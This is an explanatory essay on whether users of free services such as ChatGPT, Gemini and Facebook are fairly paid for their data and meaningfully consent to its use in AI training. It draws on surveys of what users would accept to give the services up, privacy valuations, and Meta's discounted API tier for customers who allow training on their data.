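# Free services and AI training data: are users fairly paid, and do they meaningfully consent?

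## How free services turn user activity into AI training data

AI models such as those behind ChatGPT and Gemini learn from very large collections of text, images, audio and video. Ordinary people made much of this material, often while using free forums, social networks, search engines and chatbots. The companies that train the models (developers) seldom pay these people money. Instead, people get to use the service in return for letting the company train on what they write, upload, rate and click, usually by accepting a default setting or a clause in the terms of use. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas (2026), in *The Economics of AI Training Data*, call this an implicit data exchange; a plainer name is the data-for-service bargain.

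People may object to giving their data in exchange for a free service because they think the service is too little in return, or because they think nobody properly asked for their consent. A person can hold either objection without the other, and the two require different evidence.

Outsiders know what data goes into the models mainly from developers' own documents. The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, and enforcement began on 2 August 2026. The AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a running assessment of these summaries, counts 80 of them and lists 46 models that seem to need one but don't have it. The summary for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, got a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness. Such documents are decent evidence of the kinds of data a developer uses but poor evidence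 of the amounts.

### One day of user data

Training runs in stages. In pretraining, the developer splits a huge collection of text into tokens (chunks about the size of a short word) and has the model predict each token from the ones before it. After each prediction, the training software slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* gives the example "Instead of turning left, she turned ___". A model fills in the blank more or less at random before training and with "right" or "around" afterward.

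A pretrained model can continue a text but makes a poor assistant. Developers therefore fine-tune it on a much smaller set of examples, each pairing a request with a good answer. They also use reinforcement learning from feedback, in which the model writes several answers to one request, people rate them, and training makes answers like the well-rated ones more likely. Anthropic's *Model training notice*, which describes how the company builds its Claude models, groups these later steps under the term post-training.

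Suppose a woman called Ana explains on a public forum how she fixed a leaking dishwasher. OpenAI says it may train on public forum and blog posts. According to its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the company's crawler (a program that visits web pages and copies them) gathered material for the model, and the training text also includes Common Crawl, a free archive of the web. That text contains more than ten trillion tokens, so a 300-token post makes up at most three parts in a hundred billion of it. Ana's post is best suited to pretraining, but a question followed by a good reply is already in the format of a fine-tuning example, and Anthropic notes that it may use the same material at several stages and again for later models. If Ana had posted publicly on Instagram, Meta would not have needed a crawler, since the *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for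 its Muse Spark model lists public Facebook and Instagram posts among the sources.

Ana asks ChatGPT to write to her landlord about a new dishwasher, and she corrects the draft twice. OpenAI trains on such conversations unless the user opts out (OpenAI, *How your data is used to improve model performance*). *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) found that six large US developers all appear to use chats this way by default. A developer could include the conversation in pretraining as plain text, but it is more useful after pretraining because it contains a real request, a failed attempt and the user's own account of what was wrong. Under Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026), human reviewers read a subset of chats, judge whether the answers were poor, inaccurate or harmful, and suggest better ones, which Google then uses to improve its models.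 The user's question, paired with the reviewer's answer, in effect becomes a fine-tuning example.

The EU form for official training-data summaries has one box for user interactions with the model itself and another for interactions with the provider's other products. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI ticked "No" in the first box and "Yes" in the second, naming ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex. The first answer alone would wrongly suggest that no chats were used for training. Meta answered yes to both for Muse Spark.

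Ana likes the third draft and presses the thumbs-up button. Developers use ratings in reinforcement learning because they show which answers people prefer. Even if Ana had opted out of training, her thumbs-up could release the whole conversation to OpenAI, which most users would not guess. Anthropic also stores the entire conversation when a user rates an answer, and Google collects up to the last 24 hours of chats when a user gives feedback, even if that user has turned off activity saving. OpenAI says the conversation "may be used to train our models", which would cover both using the rating directly as a reward and using ratings to choose conversations for paid reviewers.

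In the evening she searches for the law on rented appliances, reads an AI-written answer, clicks a link and comes straight back. According to Google's *Find & manage Search Services History*, if she has the relevant setting on, Google saves her queries, the results she views and the AI responses, and may train generative models on them. Here too, human reviewers may improve on the AI answers, and their versions can be used for fine-tuning.

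An older use of Ana's clicks is to train search rankings. Search Engine Roundtable's *New Court Docs* (2025) quotes passages from the US antitrust case against Google that describe how the company records which link a person chooses, how long the pointer hovers over it, and how quickly the person returns to the results. Google trains Navboost, a part of its ranking system, on 13 months of queries and clicks from users worldwide. Bing would need more than 17 years to receive as much data. Ana's quick return works much like a thumbs-down, but she doesn't know she gave one. Li, Vincent and colleagues (2023), in *The Dimensions of Data Labor*, call this kind of contribution illegible, meaning that the person producing the record doesn't know anyone is capturing it.

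### Paid annotators and scraped professionals

Developers also hire people to make training data. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI and its vendors worked with experienced professionals who produced examples of real office work. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas describe a trade in such labour, from crowd workers who label data through the firm Scale AI to specialists whom the firm Mercor supplies at an hourly rate. An annotator who rates chatbot answers all day does roughly what Ana did when she rated an answer, but earns a wage, whereas Ana got free use of a chatbot. Li and colleagues define data labour as "activities that produce digital records useful for capital generation", which deliberately covers both kinds of work.

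Novelists, illustrators and reporters are in a different position again. When a company's crawler copies an illustrator's website, the company gives her neither a wage nor a service. Her complaint also differs because her living depends on the work and copyright law may give her a claim that a casual chatbot user lacks.

The line between professionals whose work is scraped and users of a free service is blurry, though. News publishers get readers from search when Google crawls their pages, which is a kind of exchange, but Google sets the terms. Press Gazette's *How Google forced publishers to accept AI scraping as price of appearing in search* reports that Eli Collins, a vice president at Google DeepMind, confirmed in court that Google's search division could train on material that publishers had withheld from AI training, as long as the use was in search.

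Ana's forum post is also a borderline case. The forum gave her a service, but OpenAI, if its crawler took the post, gave her nothing for it, and whatever she owes the forum doesn't obviously extend to OpenAI. Some platforms charge AI companies for this data, as Reddit does by licensing its users' posts to Google. The exchange of data for a free service is clearest where one company both runs the service and trains the model, as with ChatGPT, Gemini or Instagram.

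### What each side gives and gets

Four quantities describe that clean case.

| Quantity | What it covers | How one might measure it |
|---|---|---|
| *V*, the service's worth to the user | Help with letters, answers to questions, contact with friends | The most she would pay to keep the service, or the least she would take to go without it |
| *c*, the user's cost of giving data | Lost privacy, risk of exposure, unease, a model that may compete with her own work | The least she would take to hand the data over |
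| *s*, the developer's cost of serving her | Computing, storage, staff | The company's accounts |
| *D*, the data's worth to the developer | A better model and the revenue it brings | The loss of quality or revenue without the data |

In economics, willingness to pay is the most a person would pay to get or keep something, and willingness to accept is the smallest payment she would take to give it up. These amounts can differ. For example, a student with little money might be able to pay only $5 a month for a chatbot but still refuse $30 a month to go without it. Consumer surplus is the value a person gets from a service beyond what she pays for it. If Ana would pay up to $20 a month for ChatGPT but uses it for free, her surplus is $20 a month, or somewhat less if her data counts as part of the price.

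By this accounting, Ana's net gain is *V* − *c* and the developer's is *D* − *s*. Suppose, with invented monthly figures, that *V* is $20, *c* is $2, *s* is $3 and *D* is $5. Ana gains $18 and the developer gains $2, so she gets nine-tenths of the joint gain. If *D* is $50 instead, Ana still gains $18, but the developer gains $47 and her share falls to a little over a quarter. Both sides gain in both cases. Users' preference for having the service over going without it therefore shows that *V* is larger than *c*, but not that the split is fair. A large *D* doesn't prove exploitation either, because that would require a standard for what split is fair.

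The subtraction assumes that Ana must hand over her data to get the service, but often she doesn't have to. A ChatGPT user who opts out of training can still use the chatbot. If she leaves the setting on, she bears *c* and gets no extra service today. Her data makes only a tiny contribution to a future model that she could use anyway. A defender of the bargain can reply that the chatbot is free because most people leave the setting on. That may be true if *D* is large enough to matter beside *s*. But then the bargain describes what a company receives from its users collectively, and it poorly describes the choice each user faces.

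### Where advertising comes in

Many free services made money from advertising before anyone used their data to train chatbots. Search engines sell advertisements tied to queries, and social networks sell advertisers their users' attention. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas distinguish advertising, which sells access to users, from the data-for-service bargain, in which an AI developer uses what users type to build a model and then sells the model. The distinction is sound, but the same user activity can serve both businesses. Google uses saved search history to train generative models and, subject to the user's settings, to personalise advertisements.

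If *A* is the advertising revenue from one user, the developer's gain is *D* + *A* − *s*. When *A* alone exceeds *s*, the company would have offered the service without any right to train. Google Search looks like such a case. In his 2025 remedies ruling in the antitrust case *United States v. Google LLC*, Judge Amit Mehta put Google's advertising revenue at nearly $47 billion in 2014 and more than $146 billion in 2021. Those figures make it hard to argue that users must allow AI training in exchange for free search. Selling their attention to advertisers already covered the cost of the service, and the right to train was an additional gain for Google.

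A defender can respond that user data feed back into the service. Mehta found that Google uses the data at every stage of search and to choose more relevant advertisements, and that better results draw in more users. Some of *D* therefore returns to Ana as a higher *V*, and some appears in the accounts as *A*. Adding the three without adjusting for this overlap would count the same dollars twice.

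Some companies do get cash for Ana's queries. Mehta records that in 2021 Google paid more than $26 billion to its distribution partners, such as browser developers, phone makers and wireless carriers, which controlled the default search engine on people's devices. In return, Google got both an audience for advertisements and a flow of data.

Chatbots, by contrast, started with high computing costs and no advertisements. As of August 2026, Google did not use Gemini chats to show advertisements. ChatGPT carries advertisements, and by June 2026 Search Engine Roundtable was covering its tools for advertisers. As companies earn more from advertising in chatbots, the argument that they need users' conversations to cover their costs becomes weaker.

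### Payment and consent come apart

Neither payment nor consent guarantees the other, and real or easily imagined cases fill all four combinations.

OpenAI and its vendors paid professionals to produce samples of office work, and the professionals agreed to make this data.

Payment without consent is less familiar. Journalists at the French newspaper *Le Monde* receive 25% of its AI licensing revenue, a share that Oderinwale and Kazlauskas credit to union leverage. If the licence covers the whole archive, the developer would receive even the articles of a reporter who objects to AI training, and she would still be paid.

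Voice recordings in Gemini are an example of consent without payment. Google does not use people's audio to improve its services by default, and it cites consent as its legal basis when a user turns this on. Users who do so could have kept using Gemini without agreeing, so their recordings are a gift, and it would be odd to call them cheated.

A hobby blogger whose posts end up in a crawl is neither paid nor asked for consent. OpenAI relies on "legitimate interests" to process personal information in its training data. This ground in EU data protection law allows a company to process such information without asking, provided that people's rights do not outweigh the company's reasons. Payment and consent are separate issues, so giving the blogger one would not give her the other.

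People can also be paid and agree to the work without being paid fairly or giving meaningful consent. Li and colleagues cite research on crowd workers who completed tasks despite suspicious requests that invaded their privacy, because they needed the income. Like OpenAI's professionals, these workers agreed and were paid, but it is doubtful that they were paid fairly or chose freely.

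## What free services are worth to users, and what users would ask for their data

Economists estimate what a free service is worth to its users (*V* in the accounting above) by offering people money to go without it. They can't use sales figures, because nobody pays for the service. *Using massive online choice experiments to measure changes in well-being* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and Eggers, 2019) introduced a version of this method cheap enough to use on thousands of people. Later researchers used it to value Facebook and chatbots.

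### Paying people to leave Facebook

Researchers asked each person in a representative sample of US Facebook users whether they would rather keep Facebook or give it up for a month in return for a stated sum. The sum varied from person to person, between $1 and $1,000. The researchers told participants that they would pick one in every 200 at random and carry out that person's choice. Those picked who had chosen the money were paid at the end of the month, once the researchers had checked that they had stayed off Facebook.

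Under these rules, people do best by answering honestly. Suppose Ana would need $30 to give up Facebook for a month. She would miss a chance to gain $20 if she refused a $50 offer, and she would risk losing $20 if she accepted a $10 offer. Exaggerating can't help her because her answer doesn't change the offer. Economists call such a design incentive-compatible. But the incentive is weak, because with a 1 in 200 chance that her choice is carried out, a $20 mistake costs Ana only ten cents on average.

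Researchers can estimate a demand curve from thousands of users' yes-or-no answers to different offers, even though each answer reveals little about the person who gave it. In *The Digital Welfare of Nations*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2023) made offers of $5 to $100 to 39,717 Facebook users in 13 countries. At $5, 81% refused, and at $100, 24% did. The researchers fitted a smooth curve to the refusals to estimate the median willingness to accept, which is the offer that half of users would refuse. It was $31 overall and ranged from $11 in Romania to $57 in Norway. The mean, given by the area under such a curve, can be much higher than the median if some people would refuse almost any offer.

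In the original US experiment, the median amount users wanted to give up Facebook for a month was $48.49 in 2016 and $37.76 in 2017. The fall may be due to chance, since the 95% confidence intervals ($32 to $72 and $27 to $52) overlap heavily. People who spent more time on Facebook or had more friends there wanted more money, as one would expect if the answers reflect how much people value it. *How much is social media worth?* (Corrigan, Alhabash and colleagues, 2018) used auctions with real payments instead and found that the average user wanted over $1,000 to leave for a year. That is well above twelve times the 2016 monthly median, but a few very high bids can raise an average a lot.

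For other services, Brynjolfsson, Collis and Eggers collected 64,940 answers from American internet users to a hypothetical question about giving up a whole category, such as all search engines, for a year.

| Category | Median sum to go without for a year (2017) |
|---|---|
| Search engines | $17,530 |
| Email | $8,414 |
| Maps | $3,648 |
| Video | $1,173 |
| Online shopping | $842 |
| Social media | $322 |
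| Music | $168 |
| Messaging | $155 |

The order is believable, since many people need search and email for their jobs. The dollar amounts are less reliable. The median American would apparently give up all social media for a year for $322, yet the median Facebook user wanted more than that to give up just Facebook for nine months. This is partly because the larger survey included people who hardly use social media. European students in a laboratory wanted €536 to give up WhatsApp for one month, over three times what the median American wanted to give up all messaging for a year. The same students wanted €97 for Facebook, €6.79 for Instagram and nothing for Twitter.

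The total value is large even if the dollar estimates are far off. In the 2023 study, participants picked the most and least valuable items from short lists, and the researchers used the Facebook price to convert the rankings into dollars. This method valued ten services, including Google Search, YouTube and WhatsApp, at $2.52 trillion a year across the 13 countries, about 6% of their combined GDP. Poorer users gained more relative to their incomes. Five of the eight authors worked at Meta during the research, although Savchuk (2024), in *How Much Is Your Favorite Free App Worth to You?*, reports that the company had no veto over the results.

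### Do advertisements reduce the value?

If ads were a serious nuisance to Facebook's users, people who never saw them should value Facebook more. Since 2013, Facebook has randomly assigned 0.5% of its users to a group that gets no ads in the newsfeed. In 2022, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, in *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, made 53,083 users from both groups the usual offer of money to leave Facebook for a month. The median user wanted $31.95 in the group without ads and $31.04 in the group with them.

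The gap of about ninety cents could easily be chance. If the true gap had been $3.18 or more, the researchers would have had at least an 80% chance of detecting it. So on balance, ads seem to take little away from what Facebook is worth to the typical user, perhaps because useful ads make up for irritating ones. Users with ads spent 9.4% less time on Facebook, possibly because the ads annoyed them or just sent them to other sites.

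$3.18 is small next to $31, but it is also what Facebook earned per user per month worldwide in early 2022 (in the US and Canada it earned about $16). The study could have missed a nuisance from ads worth most of that worldwide revenue. The result also applies to one user who stops seeing ads while everyone else still sees them. If all ads disappeared, Facebook would have to replace the revenue from them.

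A bigger limitation for the data-for-service bargain is that the researchers varied whether people saw advertisements but not what data Facebook used to target them. If Ana doesn't mind ads for dishwashers but hates that Facebook records what she reads, the experiment doesn't measure her objection. It therefore gives no estimate of *c*, the user's cost of giving data.

### What chatbots are worth

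In August 2025 Collis and Brynjolfsson wrote in the *Wall Street Journal* that Americans gained about $97 billion in consumer surplus from generative AI in 2024, compared with roughly $7 billion in US revenue for OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google (quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI*, 2025). They calculated the surplus by multiplying an average valuation of $98 a month by 82 million users and 12 months (reproduced in the blog post *Accounting for free goods in GDP*, 2025).

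Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues published the full method the next year in *What is Generative AI Worth?* (2026). They asked US adults whether they would give up all AI tools "like ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, or Copilot" for one month in exchange for a sum between $1 and $500. They modelled the chance that a person accepts an offer *p* as Λ(*α* + *β* ln *p*), where Λ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)) is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1, and they estimated *α* and *β* from the answers. The chance is one half where *α* + *β* ln *p* = 0, so the median valuation is e^(−*α*/*β*). The mean valuation is the area under the refusal curve, 1 − Λ(*α* + *β* ln *p*), between $0 and $500.

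The mean monthly valuation rose from $98 in July 2025 to $124.50 in March 2026. Multiplying it by 12 and by the number of adult users (98.8 million, then 115.3 million) gives a yearly surplus of $116 billion in the first survey and $172 billion in the second. Nguyen's *What is generative AI worth?*, which tracks the estimate over time, puts it at $183 billion for July 2026. The growth since March came from new users, as the average valuation fell slightly.

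The earlier figure of $97 billion for 2024 looks less reliable because it may combine that year's users with valuations from 2025. The 2026 paper dates the $98 valuation to July 2025, whereas a small survey from December 2024 found a median valuation of 52 cents.

In March 2026 the median was $11.48, up from $3.39 the previous summer, so half of users would have given up every chatbot for a month for less than $12. The mean was much higher, at $124.50, because of a minority of users. About 12% of respondents refused even $500, and if each of them counts as $500, they contribute $60 of the mean. The mean is the right figure for a national total, but the 2023 Facebook study computed its totals from medians, and doing the same here would give about $16 billion instead of $172 billion. People who use chatbots a lot may benefit greatly from them, while the typical user benefits modestly.

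The question was also hypothetical, and it covered all chatbots at once. If Ana lost only ChatGPT, she could switch to Gemini. The average respondent used 2.6 products, and using several made no significant difference to valuations, which may mean people find the products fairly interchangeable. The value of any one developer's chatbot to its users, beyond that of the next best, is therefore probably well below $124.50 a month.

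Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare the surplus with an estimated $14.2 billion in worldwide consumer revenue for 2025 and suggest that consumers get most of the gains. Their comparison leaves out *D*, the data's worth to a developer that trains on users' chats, because revenue includes only what users pay in money.

Some evidence of benefit comes from browsing records rather than from what people say they would accept. Blank, Schubert and Zhang (2026), in *The Household Impact of Generative AI*, tracked browsing on the home computers of more than 200,000 US households from 2021 to 2024. Households that take up ChatGPT may differ from others in many ways, so the researchers predicted adoption from browsing in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Households that had spent more time on sites whose functions a chatbot can take over were more likely to adopt ChatGPT later.

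Using only this predictable part of adoption, they estimate that ChatGPT raised leisure browsing by about 150 log points, to roughly four and a half times its earlier level. Time on productive tasks, such as study and job search, stayed the same. They infer from a model of how households divide their time that ChatGPT made those tasks 76% to 176% more efficient. Some caution is warranted because the effect is so large, the data cover home computers but not phones, and the estimate is right only if the 2021 habits affected later leisure solely through ChatGPT. Still, the results suggest that users gain time as well as enjoyment from ChatGPT.

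### Buying prices and selling prices

Most of these figures come from asking people how much they would take to give the service up. People give much lower figures when asked how much they would pay for it. Sunstein (2026), in *Social media, wasting time, and product traps*, describes a nationally representative US survey in which some people stated the most they would pay for a platform and others the least they would take to stop using it. The median answers for Facebook were $5 a month to use it and $99 to quit. For YouTube they were $5 and $88. In an earlier pilot survey, 46% of the Facebook users who were asked how much they would pay said they would pay nothing.

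Some gap is normal, since people often want about twice as much to give up something they own as they would pay to get it. Economists call this the endowment effect. A gap of twenty to one needs more explanation. Tight budgets can't explain much of it, because most American Facebook users could afford more than $5.

Sunstein suggests that people who have always had Facebook for free may answer "$0" to protest the idea of a fee, which would make the buying price too low. Another possibility is that social media are "wasting time goods", which people use out of habit but wouldn't miss much on reflection. In that case the buying price is about right. In *Valuing Facebook* (2019), his first report of the survey, Sunstein allowed that the selling price might also express a protest, which would make it too high.

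Economists who use selling prices reply that users already have these services, so a loss should be measured by what would compensate them for it. Sunstein himself, in *Willingness To Pay* (2025), defends both buying and selling prices as imperfect but apparently the best and most practical measures available. Brynjolfsson, Collis and Eggers add that a bias that stays the same from year to year won't distort the trend. They also ran a survey in which people ranked services against losses of income, a question closer to a buying price, and its results correlated at 0.91 with the selling prices. This is good support for the relative values of different services, but it doesn't settle whether Facebook is worth $60 a year to the typical user or nearly $1,200.

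### Would users be better off without the service?

Another objection is that people may misjudge what a service does for them. Hunt Allcott and colleagues tested this in an experiment with 2,743 Facebook users, which Sunstein recounts. The median user wanted $100 to deactivate their account for about a month. The researchers took the users who would accept less than $102 and paid a randomly chosen half of them to deactivate. Those who left became happier, more satisfied with their lives, less anxious and less depressed than those who stayed, but they also knew less about politics. The improvement in well-being was small, at 25% to 40% of what therapy typically achieves.

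After a month without Facebook, the median user still wanted about $86 to stay away for another month, down from $100 before the first. Taken at face value, experience cut the valuation by a seventh, so the first answers overstated Facebook's value, but not by much. But it is strange to want $86 to repeat a month that went better than usual. Perhaps people started from their earlier $100 and adjusted too little, or never connected their better mood with the absence of Facebook. Or they may have wanted news and contact with friends enough to accept feeling slightly worse. If so, $86 is a sensible price, and mood is too narrow a measure of what Facebook is worth to them. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is right.

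Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026), in *Product market traps in social media*, raise a harder problem for the surplus figures. They asked more than 1,000 US college students to value four weeks of TikTok and Instagram under three conditions, again with a chance that their choices would be carried out. The average user wanted $55 to quit TikTok and $47 to quit Instagram if nobody else was asked to quit. The averages fell to $39 and $37 if the researchers would also ask the other participants at the university to quit, since a platform is less useful with fewer friends on it.

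The third condition was a shutdown for every participant at the university, including the student. The average user was now willing to *pay* $24 to have TikTok shut down and $6 to have Instagram shut down. Students who didn't use the platforms were willing to pay even more.

The second and third conditions differ because nobody is left out in the third. Each person who joins a platform makes life a little worse for those who stay off it, because they worry about what they are missing. Once enough people have joined, a student who would prefer that nobody had TikTok is still better off joining. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues call this a product market trap. In the academic version of their study, *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2025), they conclude that the two platforms have positive value by the standard measure but negative value once the harm to non-users is counted.

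The share of users in the trap depends on how it is measured. In money terms, TikTok was a net loss for 60% of its users and Instagram for 46%. When asked directly, 33% of TikTok users and 57% of Instagram users said they would prefer a world without the platform. College students live unusually close to their online friends, so the fear of missing out may be weaker among other adults.

The standard figures are still correct for the decision each student faces, since a student who quits TikTok alone loses something for which she would want $55. But they are much less useful for defending the bargain. Showing that TikTok's users benefit from trading their data for TikTok requires comparing their lives with and without it, and in that comparison the average student in this sample is worse off with TikTok.

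The same argument doesn't necessarily apply to every free service. Only 5% of the students would have preferred a world without a maps app, which they used for information and not to keep up with friends. Chatbots seem more like maps, since Ana's letter to her landlord doesn't get worse when her neighbours stop using ChatGPT. When people compete, chatbots might be more like TikTok, for example if job applicants use them only because other applicants do. The chatbot surveys don't show whether this happens, because they covered only giving up the tools individually.

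### What users want for their data

Buying and selling prices differ almost as much for *c*, the user's cost of giving data. Winegar and Sunstein (2019), in *How Much Is Data Privacy Worth?*, surveyed 2,416 Americans. The median person would pay $5 a month to keep personal data private but wanted $80 to allow access to it. People wanted more if the researchers had mentioned health data first. Acquisti, John and Loewenstein (2013), in *What Is Privacy Worth?*, had already found in a field experiment that people's valuations of privacy depend on whether they are asked to buy it or sell it, and even on the order of the options.

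Put next to Sunstein's figures for Facebook, these prices allow nearly any conclusion.

| Median per month | Facebook | Privacy of personal data |
|---|---|---|
| Would pay to have it | $5 | $5 |
| Would take to give it up | $99 | $80 |

A defender of the bargain can subtract the $5 that people would pay for privacy from the $99 they want for leaving Facebook, and report that users are $94 ahead. A critic can subtract the $80 they want for their data from the $5 they would pay for Facebook, and report that users lose $75. With selling prices on both sides the gain is $19, and with buying prices it is zero. (The figures come from separate surveys, and neither concerned AI training, so none of these differences is an estimate of anyone's actual gain.)

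The right pairing depends on what the user already has, because a selling price suits something she has and a buying price suits something she would need to acquire. The critic's calculation fits a newcomer, who has her data but not the service. The defender's calculation fits an established user under an opt-out default, who has the service and must act to get privacy. The default setting therefore changes which of two very different prices seems relevant.

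However, newcomers keep signing up, which is hard to explain if they expect to lose $75 a month. Either the stated prices predict behaviour poorly, or people don't think of signing up as handing over data.

People also value some types of data more than others. Prince and Wallsten, in *How Much is Privacy Worth Around the World and Across Platforms*, found that Germans wanted $15.43 a month to share their bank balance. Across the countries in the study, people wanted least for permission to send them ads, and the average respondent in Argentina, Colombia and Mexico would have paid a little to receive them. Consistent with the Facebook experiment, people don't seem to mind ads much, but they do mind sharing certain facts.

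Chats can contain those same facts. In *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, Tran, Lu and colleagues (2025) surveyed 300 US ChatGPT users, of whom 82% called chatbot conversations sensitive or highly sensitive. On average, they were unwilling to give a chatbot access to their search history, email or device, even in exchange for a subscription worth $200 a month. Yet 47% had discussed their health with ChatGPT and 35% their finances. Their refusal doesn't measure what they would ask for the use of their chats in training, because it concerned extra data they had so far kept from the chatbot. But it suggests that *c* can be large for some kinds of data, and that we can't safely infer a small *c* because people keep chatting.

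### Valuing the service is not valuing the data

Ana could opt out of training and keep using ChatGPT, so the value she gets from it is not necessarily given in return for her data, even if the selling prices are right and that value is large. The surplus figures measure what she would lose if the whole service disappeared.

Most people refuse small sums to give up Facebook, and they say they would want thousands of dollars to live without search. This is evidence against the claim that users get nothing from free services. The social-media trap weakens this evidence for TikTok and Instagram but barely affects it for search or maps. Whether a large gain for users also makes the exchange fair depends partly on how much the developer gains.

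A developer's gain can't be inferred from how much users value its service. The European students in the laboratory valued WhatsApp far more than the other services, but Brynjolfsson, Collis and Eggers note that it had no advertising revenue at the time. They also point out that when a free service carries advertisements, its value to users need not rise or fall with its advertising revenue. The same is true of training data. A chat that saves Ana an afternoon may add nothing new to a model's training, while a correction she types in ten seconds may be worth more to the developer than to her.

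## What developers pay for user data when they pay

Developers usually pay nothing for user data beyond the service itself, so there are few market prices to compare with the sums users say they want. Since August 2026, however, Meta has offered a lower price on one of its AI models to customers who let it train on their data.

### Meta's contributor tier

Meta sells access to its Muse Spark model through an API, which lets customers' software send requests to the model. Customers pay by the token for input (what they send) and output (what the model writes). According to Meta's *Muse Spark 1.3*, the product page for the version released in September, the standard tier costs $1.25 per million input tokens and $4.25 per million output tokens. The contributor tier costs $0.10 and $0.20 for the same amounts. Meta labels the contributor tier "Used to improve our products" and the standard tier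 "Not used to improve our products".

Meta's *Models* documentation describes the contributor version of Muse Spark 1.2 as the ordinary 1.2 model, offered at a heavy discount in return for permission to train future models on the customer's prompts and the model's answers.

Take a programmer who uses 10 million input tokens and 2 million output tokens in a month.

| | Standard | Contributor |
|---|---|---|
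| 10 million input tokens | $12.50 | $1.00 |
| 2 million output tokens | $8.50 | $0.40 |
| Monthly bill | $21.00 | $1.40 |

The programmer saves $19.60, or 93%, by letting Meta train on her work. In *The Ads Model Reimagines AI APIs*, the venture capitalist Tomasz Tunguz treats such a price difference as the value Meta places on the data. He assumes 30 input tokens for every output token, which he considers typical of AI agents, and estimates that value at $1.24 per million tokens. He calculates that a company processing a billion tokens a day would pay about $454,000 a year to keep its data out of training. The same method gives $1.63 per million tokens for the programmer, because a larger share of her tokens is output.

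### Why $19.60 is not the price of the data

The discount is oddly structured for a payment for data. If it is one, Meta pays three and a half times as much per token for text its own model wrote as for text the customer supplied, since it takes $4.05 off a million output tokens and $1.15 off a million input tokens. Some of that output is the model's reasoning before it answers, which Meta bills at the output rate (de Paola, Treacy and Walters, 2026, *Build with Muse Spark, now available on Meta Model API*). Output has some training value because it records how the model handled a real task, but it would be a coincidence if that value followed Meta's price list so closely.

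The amount a developer saves by sharing data also depends on how much of her input is cached, even though Meta gets the same data either way. An AI agent resends the earlier part of a long session with each new request, and Meta charges less for text it has recently processed, called cached input. The price per million cached tokens is $0.15 on the standard tier and $0.002 on the contributor tier. If 8 million of the programmer's 10 million input tokens were cached, she would save $11.58 instead of $19.60.

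A simpler explanation is that Meta cut every price on its list by more than 90% for customers who accept a condition. It had reasons for the discount besides wanting the data.

One is to win customers from its rivals. Meta started selling Muse Spark in July, before the contributor tier existed. Even then, Martin Peers thought the company meant to subsidise the model to gain market share (*Meta Finds a New Way to Spend a Fortune on AI*). *Meta Sparks A Price War* reports that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called other labs' pricing "very extreme". M.G. Siegler, in *If You're Not Paying for the Tokens*, sees the contributor tier as part of the same effort and notes that its output price is about the same as that of the Chinese developer DeepSeek. On this view, some of the $19.60 is a marketing expense.

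The gap also overstates what Meta gives up, because many contributor customers would never have paid the standard price. Suppose a fraction *q* of them would have paid $21.00 and the rest would have gone elsewhere. Without the discount, Meta would earn an average of *q* × ($21.00 − *s*) per customer, where *s* is the cost of serving one. With it, Meta earns $1.40 − *s* plus *D*, the worth of the data. The discount therefore pays for itself if

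*D* > *q* × ($21.00 − *s*) − ($1.40 − *s*).

If everyone would have paid full price (*q* = 1), the data must be worth at least $19.60. If only one in ten would have, and serving a customer costs $1, the data must be worth at least $1.60. If none would have, at the same serving cost, Meta comes out 40 cents ahead even if the data is worthless. Outsiders don't know the actual serving cost. If it is $5 and one in ten would have paid full price, the threshold rises to $5.20.

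The contributor tier also looks like price discrimination, which means charging customers different prices for much the same thing based on what they will pay. A bank will pay a lot to keep confidential code out of training, while a student with a hobby project may not care. The training condition would separate these customers even if Meta deleted the data without using it. InternetUA's *Дані користувачів замість повної оплати* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a TechCrunch report, cites the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan's view that large companies deliberately choose more expensive business plans to protect their data.

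The tiers also have different request limits. LiteLLM's *Day 0 support*, a notice from a firm whose software connects customers to many models, lists 100 requests a minute for the contributor tier and 3,000 for the standard tier. A large business might pay the standard price just for the higher limit.

In November, Meta launched a smaller model, Muse Ember, which costs $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens for requests of up to 200,000 input tokens, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Prices Muse Ember at $0.10 Per Million Input Tokens* (2026). Ember scores 36 on a general index of model ability, and Meta's figure for Muse Spark 1.3 is 37, according to TrustList's *Muse Ember* (2026). The programmer's monthly tokens would cost $2.00 on Ember. If she finds the two models about equally useful, and if Ember's price doesn't require her to let Meta train on her data, the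 contributor tier saves her only 60 cents a month. The models may well differ on her particular work, but her data can hardly have lost 97% of its value because Meta released another product.

ModelIndex.ai's price tracker, *Muse Wonder API Pricing & Speed* (2026), listed only a standard price for Meta's Muse Wonder on 13 October, the day after its release, while the contributor prices for Muse Spark were unchanged. If Meta were simply buying data by the token, one would also expect it to offer a discount on Wonder, its stronger model, which customers use for harder problems.

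The data presumably still has value to Meta, which has gone to some trouble to record people at work. *Meta Offers Discount for AI Usage in Exchange for Training Data* reports that in April the company began recording its own employees' keystrokes, mouse movements and screens to train models to use computers, then suspended the programme in June after the recordings leaked inside the company. Mario Zechner, who built the open coding tool Pi, makes a stronger claim for the value of such data. InternetUA quotes him attributing the big improvement in coding agents between April and October 2025 to Anthropic's tool Claude Code, which by default kept users' sessions for reinforcement learning. Zechner is an outsider to Anthropic, so this is an informed guess.

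Tunguz thinks Meta is getting a bargain. At $1.24 per million tokens, a 3,000-token exchange costs Meta about a third of a cent, whereas he estimates that specialist labelling firms charge $5 to $50 for one verified example of expert reasoning. Much of that difference arises because an expert has checked the labelling firm's example, while Meta has to find the useful parts of whatever its customers typed.

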